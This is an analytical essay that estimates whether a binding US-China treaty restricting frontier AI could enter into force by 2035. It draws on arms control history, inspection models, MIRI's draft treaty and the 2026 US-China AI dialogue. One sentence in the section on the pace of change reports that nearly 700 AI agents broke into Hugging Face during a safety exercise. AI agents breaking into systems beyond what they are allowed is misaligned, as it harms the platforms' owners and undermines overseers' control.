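Inspections were in dispute in both the test ban talks and the biological weapons talks. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this problem explains much of the shortage of arms control agreements. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals could usually both gain by agreeing to the balance of power they would otherwise reach by arming. Coe and Vaynman say that a state could remove the fear of secret cheating, which people often blame for the lack of such deals, by allowing inspections. It may refuse because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

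Their model has one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. In each round the first state can cheat at a cost k, with a probability λ of obtaining the new weapons. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the monitor detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of later rounds, the first state will keep to the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is the largest reward the monitor can offer for compliance, which the cheat loses if found out. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than under punishment. The left side includes λ because a successful cheat also reveals itself.

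With invented values of S = 4, G = 10 and k = 0.2, the monitor needs at least a 31% chance of detecting an attempt if cheating succeeds 20% of the time in each round, and 92% if it succeeds 40% of the time. Monitoring therefore has to be closer when a state could arm in secret more quickly.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, above which the monitor would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Suppose the monitor would learn that much if inspections raised detection above 80%. A deal would then be possible in the first example but not the second. If a state's own satellites and spies already meet the minimum, the two sides can make a deal without inspections.

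Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms races. The first is Iraq's after the 1991 Gulf War. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. US officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

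The second case is the period between the world wars, when Britain, the United States, Japan and other powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in a yard that spies could watch. They made no similar deal on aircraft or armies. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly. Inspections had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain refused them for itself. Its navy warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level" and that safety depended on other countries not knowing this.

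Coe and Vaynman compare pairs of Cold War negotiations. An American proposal in 1964 to freeze nuclear forces failed, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972, by which time satellites could count missile launchers. Talks on intermediate-range missiles failed between 1980 and 1983, when the United States asked for inspections "anytime anywhere". American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections at their own sites. The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced the INF Treaty. By then Soviet leaders had concluded that military secrecy was hiding incompetence more than strength, and the two sides agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the others.

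The paired cases are the most persuasive evidence, because the rivals stayed the same while the means of monitoring changed. But Soviet leadership also changed between the two INF rounds, and it's hard to separate the effects. The cases also don't show how often the problem decides a negotiation. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure is little help in estimating what share of failed proposals failed over inspections.

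The model also implies that rivals will always reach a deal if monitoring doesn't endanger either side. Two of the four failures above are hard to reconcile with this. Nelson attributes the failure of the Vienna talks to weak interest, and Pakistan's objection to the cut-off treaty concerned India's existing stocks. The biological weapons protocol fits the model well, and the Baruch Plan fits in part. The trade-off is a good reason for forecasters to lower their estimate of the chance of signature when a treaty needs intrusive inspections, but its absence isn't a reason to assume that states will sign.

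### Agreements between hostile states

*Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) argues, however, that enemies have signed arms agreements many times, in bad times as well as good. Its main example is the INF Treaty. States don't need to trust each other, but each does need to believe that the other sees a benefit in the deal. Vaynman is also an author of the theory, so the paper and the theory are meant to be compatible.

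Past cheating doesn't always prevent a new agreement either. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty. The United States still negotiated the INF Treaty and START I with the Soviets while that dispute was unresolved.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, thinks it is a fantasy to expect hostile states to limit capabilities they regard as critical to their political goals. The INF Treaty counts against this view, because the Soviet Union gave up about twice as many missiles as the United States. A sceptic could answer that those missiles were not critical, since Moscow could hit the same targets with longer-range ones.

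The two sides are partly answering different questions. The INF Treaty shows that enemies can conclude a demanding agreement, but a list of such successes, like any other list of signed treaties, can't show how often enemies tried and failed.

It is harder to predict whether talks will begin at all. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, the political scientist Weisiger doubts that Cold War false alarms did much to make governments more open to arms control. He thinks a nuclear crisis in South Asia would give governments a reason to negotiate, but that small arsenals are also harder to inspect without endangering them. Vaynman's latest book argues that uncertainty caused by domestic changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreement possible, according to a summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). A forecaster would look for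 events like Gorbachev's coming to power in 1985, though these are also difficult to predict.

### Counting the failures

Nelson has the most useful count of failed talks. She lists 43 arms control negotiations that involved the United States between 1945 and 2010, and 35 of them ended in an agreement (81%, although her text gives 78%).

| Negotiations | Number | Reached agreement |
|---|---|---|
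| Between two states | 21 | 16 (76%) |
| Among several states | 22 | 19 (86%) |
| Nuclear weapons | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Conventional weapons | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| Sea and space | 8 | 3 (38%) |

The last four rows don't add up to 43 because Nelson leaves some types of negotiation out of that breakdown. Her 81% is probably too high for a binding treaty between rivals, because it counts non-binding agreements as successes and includes modest ones, such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. It also omits the biological weapons protocol and the cut-off treaty. Adding the protocol alone would lower the chemical and biological row from five of five to five of six.

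Her eight failures appear to be the Baruch Plan, a 1958 conference on surprise attack, the test ban talks that ended in 1980, the Vienna troop talks, two sets of talks in the late 1970s on anti-satellite weapons and arms sales, and the Geneva and Reykjavik summits of 1985 and 1986. Washington and Moscow took part in all of them, so the eight cases can be added to the 15 major agreements the two governments signed, all of which are also on Nelson's list.

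| Cases counted | Number | Signed | In force within five years | Ever in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreements only | 15 | 100% | 10 (67%) | 12 (80%) |
| Plus Nelson's failures, without the two summits | 21 | 71% | 10 (48%) | 12 (57%) |
| Plus all eight of Nelson's failures | 23 | 65% | 10 (43%) | 12 (52%) |
| Plus the cut-off treaty and the biological weapons protocol | 25 | 60% | 10 (40%) | 12 (48%) |

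These figures are rough. The 15 successes include only major agreements, but the failures include some minor ones, which lowers the success rate. Almost all proposals that never reached formal talks are missing, which raises it. The second error is probably larger, because governments can make proposals quickly.

The count also depends on whether a case is one attempt or one subject. At least four of the eight failures were followed by a later treaty on the same subject. The test ban was open for signature by 1996, a treaty on forces in Europe followed the Vienna talks, and the two summits led towards the INF Treaty. Counting attempts is better for forecasting whether the current talks will succeed, and counting subjects is better for forecasting whether a subject will ever produce a treaty. The rate for subjects should be higher, but over a longer time.

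Estimating how often proposed agreements are signed requires a list of proposals that includes the unsuccessful ones. In Kreps's dataset of proposed agreements, the share signed would be the number of rows with a signature date divided by the total number of rows. Estimating the share signed by a deadline would also require the date of each proposal. Uppsala University's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a larger database that goes back to 1817, but it covers agreements, so it includes only the successes.

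With either source, we would still have to decide what counts as a serious proposal. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that governments negotiate to disarm, to make the military balance more stable, and to gain an advantage, often all at once. A government that mainly wants an advantage may offer terms it expects the other side to refuse. Counting every such offer would make the chance of signature look very small, while counting only the offers that led to long negotiations would bring back much of the original bias. A workable rule is to count a proposal once the states whose consent it needs have agreed to discuss it, and to estimate the chance of reaching that point separately.

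### Treaties that nobody has begun to negotiate

The after-signature rate does the most damage when a forecaster applies it to a treaty that is still only an idea. Take the cut-off treaty at the end of 1993, with the General Assembly's unanimous support. The record of universal treaties gave a 91% chance of entry into force, but only for finished texts with signatures on them. If talks had a 50% chance of beginning, an invented figure, and Nelson's 81% was a fair guide to whether they would succeed, the chance of entry into force was

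0.50 × 0.81 × 0.91 = 0.37

or 37%. Even that was generous for a conference in which any member could prevent the talks from starting.

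## What a frontier AI treaty would have to pass through

At the end of 1993, the fissile material cut-off treaty had the UN General Assembly's support, but no one was negotiating it. In late 2026, a frontier AI treaty has less support. Researchers have written draft texts, and the United States and China have begun a dialogue on AI risks, but neither government has announced negotiations on a binding limit.

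### Who would have to join

The most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement that needs only the United States and China at the start, as the first members of its governing council. They would then draw in other states with offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, and with sanctions if necessary.

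MIRI's researchers don't think a deal between the United States and China would be enough for long. They expect the next closest country to catch up, probably within a couple of years, unless the agreement also restrains everyone else. A forecaster could therefore count the treaty as adopted once it binds the United States and China, and treat other states' participation as part of its effectiveness. Requiring nearly every country to join from the outset would be a much harder test. Finke's version, with NATO and China, would need 33 ratifications if it could not enter into force without every signatory.

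MIRI has also published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has 15 articles, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence. The drafters offer the treaty as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law.

The draft has no entry-into-force clause. Some of its deadlines run from the date of entry into force, such as the 120 days allowed for moving large groups of AI chips to declared sites, but no article specifies how many states must ratify, or which ones. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, all the negotiating states would have to consent to be bound. With two governments, this would work like any bilateral treaty. If 50 governments negotiated the text, each would have a veto, and the treaty would be harder to bring into force than the nuclear test ban.

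The draft also differs from the plan on who would be in charge. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, each with one vote and no veto. Ten members make a quorum, and a simple majority of those voting can change the limit on how much computing power developers may use to train an AI system. Six governments could therefore tighten the limit on American and Chinese companies against the wishes of both countries. Like the Baruch Plan, the draft denies the great powers a veto, and senators could object to that.

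Countries that stay outside would face more pressure than under past arms treaties. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. If there were credible evidence that any state, member or not, was working towards superintelligence, members could act against it, with military force as a last resort. A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice, twice what the test ban requires, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

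These terms would probably deter early joiners more than late ones. Once the United States and China are members, a smaller country has strong reasons to follow. But a government that joined first would be accepting inspections, the risk of being outvoted and a difficult exit. The two main powers would probably be more likely to sign a text with weaker terms.

Neither MIRI text deals with approval by the US Senate. The draft obliges each member to pass the laws needed to penalise banned AI research, which in the United States would take both houses of Congress, not just the Senate. An executive agreement approved by both houses may therefore be a more natural route than a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The statute that restricts arms limits made without a treaty allows this route, and a cap on private companies' AI training might not count as a limit on "armaments".

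### The AI treaty already open for signature

One binding treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* describes the convention as the first binding international treaty specifically on AI governance. The convention sets principles such as transparency, oversight and non-discrimination.

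The convention needs five ratifications, three or more of which must come from the Council's own members, and takes effect three months after it has them, according to Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark*. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories (20 states and the European Union), according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states, since the EU is not one. Fifteen of the signatories are member states.

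The convention is not in force, so the EU cannot yet be a party to it, although CADE calls it "formally party". The convention is also slow compared with the universal arms treaties, half of which were in force within about 20 months. It needs only five ratifications but had one after almost 26 months.

That record is a poor basis for forecasting a restriction on frontier AI. The convention applies to AI use by public bodies and by companies acting for them, while each state decides how to deal with the rest of the private sector, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. The EU declared that it would meet its obligations on private companies through its existing AI Act. No signatory has to stop developing anything, and China and Russia have not signed. The delay in ratification probably has more to do with low priority than with rivalry.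 Four more ratifications next spring would be weak evidence that the United States and China would accept a cap on their leading companies. The convention is more like the regional arms treaties, many of which also required little of their members.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first session in September during a round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

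Later that month, Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", doesn't mean that the governments are discussing a ban on superintelligence in MIRI's sense. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but it still calls the subject artificial intelligence (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

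The two governments also want different forums. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a Chinese spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If that difference carried over into treaty talks, China might favour a treaty open to every state, while the United States might favour a bilateral one.

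In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He added that the countries should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Six days later the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

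Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day, again without details.

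The most specific result came from Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reported that the written statements after the meeting did not include this agreement. Xi and President Joe Biden reached a similar understanding in 2024 about decisions to fire nuclear weapons. Both are political commitments that do not limit AI development.

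Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect a system for reporting incidents but no comprehensive agreement on governing AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

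If a proposal counts only once the necessary states have agreed to discuss it, an incident channel counts but a frontier AI treaty does not. An incident channel need not lead to a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in the same year as the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but the treaty came out of separate talks. The current dialogue is a modest reason to raise the estimated chance that treaty talks begin, but it is almost no evidence about whether they would succeed.

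### What Congress has done

Just before Xi's September visit, 17 senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on the development, testing and use of frontier AI, and to consider a mutual pause, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) describes all 17 as Democrats. They make up about a quarter of the 67 votes a treaty needs when all 100 senators vote, but a letter open for signature for a few days is a poor measure of how many others would vote yes.

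In a speech at the Pro-Human Assembly, Senator Bernie Sanders called for Trump and Xi to negotiate an AI treaty, citing the agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev (Common Dreams, *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*, 2026). The scheduled speakers included Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar then introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill would be domestic law and would not bind China. But if a version of it passed, the United States would already have accepted most of the limits a treaty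 would impose, and ratification would mainly bind other countries to the same limits.

The clearest opposition has come from the president. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. After the Shenzhen meeting he was open to "reasonable" regulation. A president can block a treaty without a vote in Congress, so Trump's position currently matters more than how many senators would support one.

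### How it compares with past arms treaties

Six features of a frontier AI treaty could affect whether states sign and ratify it. The table gives the likely direction of each effect and the strength of the evidence.

| Feature | Effect on the odds of adoption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two indispensable states | Raises them, compared with a long required list | Moderate: ten bilateral treaties and one long list |
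| Private developers | Probably lowers them | Weak: two close cases with opposite results |
| Verification by inspection | Lowers them | Fairly strong for past treaties, untested for AI |
| Commercial stakes | Lowers them | Moderate: few cases, but direct statements by Trump |
| Speed of technical change | Probably lowers them | Weak: a plausible mechanism and few precedents |
| Partisan alignment | Raises them for a treaty signed by a Republican president, lowers them for a Democrat's | Moderate: 15 agreements, but only three votes since 1999 |

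A treaty that needs only two states to join avoids the test ban's problem of needing 44 ratifications. Bilateral treaties still have a mixed record, because no other state can replace one that refuses. If more countries learn to build frontier systems, the first two will have less reason to accept limits without them, and more states will have to join.

Governments owned the missiles they limited in the Cold War, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent, because the Senate approved it even though it applied to private factories. But the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol, partly to protect commercial secrets. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes more intrusive measures than either agreement, including continuous monitoring of large chip clusters and a requirement that developers of medium-sized AI systems hand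 over their training code.

Companies may not all oppose a treaty. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for more government oversight, and employees at several AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill, according to the Los Angeles Times. But supporting safety rules is different from supporting a halt to a company's main line of work, so this is only a small reason for optimism.

Verification has delayed or ended more arms agreements, including the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, than any other technical issue covered here. For AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that checking compliance is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. But satellites can't see what a chip is computing, and MIRI's researchers think inspectors would at first need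 continuing physical access to the chips. Their proposed agreement would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept at a monitored site.

The draft would also require a country to allow inspections of suspect sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. These terms are close to the "anytime anywhere" inspections that the United States proposed and then dropped in the INF talks. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman identify. The MIRI researchers' claim that the system would work is plausible, but they advocate the treaty, and no government has tried the system.

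Limits on nuclear weapons usually saved governments money or freed it for other uses. A limit on AI development would reduce the expected profits of some very large companies, and MIRI's researchers accept that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he would reject rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The nearest precedent is the 1925 arms traffic convention, where the fear of losing sales probably held exporters back. Public opinion may help a treaty. In the 2026 midterm elections, voters from both parties showed opposition to unfettered growth in data centres, according to WGCU, although a dispute about local noise and pollution may not turn into support for a treaty.

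The pace of change creates a problem during ratification itself. MIRI's researchers estimate that the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. Over the 20 months that the median universal arms treaty took to enter into force, a fixed limit on computing power would come to allow systems that had needed about six times as much when governments signed:

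3^(20/12) ≈ 6.2

Over five years the factor would be 243. Legislators would be voting on a limit that had become much looser than the one negotiators agreed to.

The draft treaty addresses this by letting its director-general tighten the limit immediately when delay would be dangerous, with the council deciding within 30 days whether to keep the change. This avoids the formal amendments that have taken years in other treaties, but the Senate would have to approve a limit that foreign governments can change. Rapid progress could help adoption if it produces incidents that frighten governments into negotiating. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026, and the September agreement on an incident channel followed. It is unclear whether the incident caused the agreement, and governments can accept a channel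 far more easily than a limit.

Republican senators have lately been much more willing to support a treaty from a Republican president. The Democratic senators who wrote to Trump in September were asking him for an agreement, and treaties have done best when a Republican president has had Democratic support. If every Democrat voted for the treaty, Trump would need 11 Republican votes in the Senate that meets in January 2027. A Democratic president would probably find it harder to win Republican votes.

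AI may not follow the pattern of nuclear weapons. Blackburn and Bannon are both on the speakers' list, which suggests that concern about AI crosses party lines, but Trump's support for the industry could make restricting AI a Democratic cause before anyone drafts a treaty. The favourable combination will also end when Trump leaves office in January 2029.

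## A worked estimate for a frontier AI treaty

The estimate below puts a number on how much inspections lower a treaty's chances of entering into force and how much a short list of states that must ratify raises them. Its starting values come from the historical tallies where they exist and from judgement where they don't, so the results are illustrative. Readers who disagree with an input can change it and redo the multiplication.

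### The event and its deadline

This section estimates the probability that a binding treaty restricting frontier AI development will be in force for both the United States and China before 1 January 2035. A treaty that only required governments to report on AI projects would not count, because it would not restrict development. Other states need not join.

The deadline is about eight years away. A treaty signed in late 2034 would have almost no time to enter into force, so the calculation requires signature by the end of 2031, which leaves at least three years for ratification. Adoption then has five factors:

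adoption = P(talks begin) × P(signed by the end of 2031 | talks begin) × P(US approves | signed) × P(China ratifies | US approves) × P(clause met | both ratify)

The last three steps must all happen before the deadline.

### Whether talks begin

No tally supplies the first factor. Here "talks" means formal negotiations on a binding limit, starting early enough to finish by 2031.

Talks may well begin, because many Americans want AI to advance more slowly. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of adults, including a majority in each party, said that AI was developing too fast. Some people who build AI agree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the leading AI company Anthropic, argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about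 the summer and that companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up.

Someone can support slowing AI development at home without supporting a treaty. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for an American law. They include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). But Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A treaty that bound China would answer that objection only if inspectors could confirm that China was complying.

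The American government is further from a treaty than the companies are. An executive order rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The Sanders and Casar bills to ban superintelligence were still in committee. Sanders intends to revive his bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

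The dialogue between Washington and Beijing could turn into negotiations, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* stresses that the dialogue it describes is not a negotiation. Each side would share its evaluations of specific risks and its methods for dealing with them. Relations are also fragile. The Straits Times reported that the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and that Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Wu Xinbo, a Chinese scholar quoted by Global Times, thinks that the Republican losses in the midterm elections have not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

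The central case gives talks a 20% chance of beginning before January 2029, while Trump is president, and a 38% chance of beginning in time under his successor if they haven't begun by then. Together these give

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38 = 0.50

or 50%. The low case uses 25% and the high case 80%. Such a wide range is uncomfortable, but the evidence doesn't justify a narrower one.

### Whether talks produce a signed treaty

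Of 25 past attempts at arms agreements that needed Washington and Moscow, 15 ended in a signed text, or 60%. The central case lowers this to 40%:

- Ten points come off because a treaty would need inspectors inside data centres. Many past negotiators also fought over inspections, so the 60% already reflects an ordinary amount of that trouble, and this adjustment covers only the extra.
- Five points come off for the commercial cost of a limit on AI.
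- Five points come off because the 60% has no time limit. Talks that opened in the middle of 2030 and took 20 months, like those on conventional forces in Europe, would finish in early 2032, just too late.

Converting an adjustment into cases helps test whether its size is reasonable. Taking 20 points off 60% means turning five of the 15 successes into failures. A forecaster who finds that excessive should take off less. The low estimate is 25%, and the high estimate is the unadjusted 60%.

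The central chance of signature by the end of 2031 is therefore 0.50 × 0.40 = 20%.

### From signature to entry into force

Congress approved 11 of the 15 major agreements between Washington and Moscow within five years of signature. A treaty signed at the end of 2031 would have only three years for approval. With that limit, the count falls to ten of 15, or 67%, because the Senate took a few weeks more than three years to approve START II.

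The central estimate is 60%, after subtracting seven percentage points for company opposition and senators' objections to inspections. This adjustment is smaller than the one before signature because the same objections should not be counted twice at full strength. A president who has signed a treaty despite these objections has probably also counted the likely votes in the Senate.

China has joined ten of the 15 universal arms treaties and signed but not ratified one more, the test ban, for a rate of ten in 11, or 91%. That rate is a little high, because China joined most of the ten after they were in force, when it could see who else was bound. But the treaty it left unratified is the one the US Senate rejected, and this factor assumes that the United States has already approved. These two effects roughly cancel, so the central value is 90%.

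The last factor is the chance that the treaty takes effect once both countries have ratified it or are ready to. Washington and Moscow both approved nine of their ten bilateral agreements, and all of those except START II entered into force (eight of nine, or 89%). The central value of 90% assumes that the treaty needs only these two countries to take effect. The low value of 70% allows for some conditions on entry into force or a requirement that other states join.

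| Factor | Starting value | Adjustment | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks begin | None | Judgement | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Signed by the end of 2031, given talks | 60% (15 of 25) | −20 points | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| US approves, given signature | 67% (10 of 15) | −7 points | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| China ratifies, given US approval | 91% (10 of 11) | −1 point | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Clause met, given both | 89% (8 of 9) | +1 point | 70% | 90% | 95% |
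| **Adoption before 2035** | | | **1.4%** | **9.7%** | **35%** |

In the central case,

0.50 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.097

or about 10%. A treaty signed between 2032 and 2034 might also make the deadline. If there were a 5% chance of such a signature, followed by a 30% chance of entry into force in time, it would add 1.5 points and bring the total to about 11%.

The low end of the 1% to 35% range assumes that every input is unfavourable, and the high end assumes that every input is favourable, so the range is not a confidence interval. If the inputs were unrelated, either case would be very unlikely. They are related, though, because good relations between the two countries would help at every step.

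A simpler version has only two factors. If the low, central and high probabilities are 10%, 25% and 50% for signature, and 30%, 60% and 80% for entry into force after signature, the probabilities of adoption are 3%, 15% and 40%. The central figure is higher than in the five-factor version, but the spread is about as wide. The extra factors therefore show where the uncertainty is but do not remove much of it.

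### Why each factor depends on the one before

The 60% is the estimated chance that the Senate would approve a treaty that an American president and China's leader have both decided to sign. A forecaster might think the Senate would have only a 15% chance of approving an AI treaty if it had to vote this winter, and that may be right. But it would be a mistake to replace the 60% with 15%, because no president is going to submit such a treaty this winter. Doing so would reduce the estimated chance of adoption from 10% to about 2%.

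A signed frontier AI treaty will already have overcome many of the political obstacles. Negotiators will have dropped terms that one side could not get approved at home. Companies will have given their views during the talks, and something will probably have changed the minds of people who now oppose a limit.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 25% chance that an AI crisis will seriously alarm both governments in the next few years.

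| | Chance | Treaty signed | In force in time, given signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 25% | 50% | 60% |
| No crisis | 75% | 10% | 30% |

The overall chance of signature is 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 20%, the same as in the central case. The chance of adoption is

0.25 × 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0975

or about 10%. A forecaster who ignored the connection would average the last column across both rows, get 37.5%, and multiply it by 20%. That gives 7.5%, which is too low because most signed treaties would come from the futures with a crisis, where ratification is easier. Those futures are a quarter of the total but account for 77% of the adoptions.

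Making a cautious correction at each step can also push an estimate too low. Nine of the 15 agreements between Washington and Moscow entered into force within three years, which Laplace's rule turns into 59%. Applying the rule separately to American approval, Chinese ratification and the clause gives 65%, 85% and 82%, and their product is only 45%. Each correction is sensible by itself, but together they add an imaginary failure three times. A forecaster who splits a process into steps should therefore compare the product with a direct count of the whole process, if there is one. In the central case, the three steps after signature multiply to 49%, compared with 60% in the direct count. The 11-point gap is a deliberate deduction for AI, but a 40-point deduction would be hard to defend.

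### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time to its low or high value and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input changed | Its range | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Talks begin | 25% to 80% | 4.9% to 15.6% |
| Signed, given talks | 25% to 60% | 6.1% to 14.6% |
| US approves | 40% to 80% | 6.5% to 13.0% |
| Clause met | 70% to 95% | 7.6% to 10.3% |
| China ratifies | 80% to 95% | 8.6% to 10.3% |

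The factors multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the result, and the ranking depends only on how uncertain each factor is. The two steps before signature rank first, and they also have the weakest historical evidence. Learning more about whether the next president will want talks would improve the estimate more than another week spent on individual senators' voting records.

China matters a great deal to the estimate, but mainly before ratification. The chance that talks begin and lead to a signed treaty already accounts for whether China's leaders would accept a limit. Most of the uncertainty about Beijing is gone by the time of ratification, so that step hardly changes the result.

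### Changing what counts

The chance of American approval rises if an executive agreement approved by both houses of Congress also counts. Democrats will also control the House in the Congress that meets in January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 seats, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). If every Democrat were in favour, an agreement would need only four Republican senators, compared with 11 for a treaty. Trump would have no reason to veto approval of an agreement he had negotiated, though he said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress.

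This might raise the chance of American approval from 60% to 75%, and of adoption from 10% to 12%. The gain is modest because the agreement must still be negotiated and signed, and China must still ratify it. It is also uncertain, because this Congress ends in January 2029 and, in the central case, the agreement would probably be signed after that, if it is signed at all. An agreement made on the president's authority alone might raise the chance of American approval to 95% and of adoption to 15%, though Congress would probably still have to pass laws to enforce the limits on private companies.

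A longer list of required states has a larger effect. Suppose 20 listed states must ratify the treaty, including the United States and China. If each of the other 18 has a 95% chance of ratifying in time and they decide independently, there is about a 40% chance that all 18 do.

| Definition | Adoption before 2035 |
|---|---|
| Treaty between the United States and China | 10% |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress also counts | 12% |
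| Agreement on the president's authority also counts | 15% |
| 20 required states, the other 18 at 99% each | 8% |
| 20 required states, the other 18 at 95% each | 4% |

A list of 20 states that must ratify might make signature more likely, as the test ban treaty's list seems to have done for Russia and the United Kingdom. But if each of the 18 states has a 95% chance of ratifying, the list would have to raise the chance of signature from 20% to about 50% to break even.

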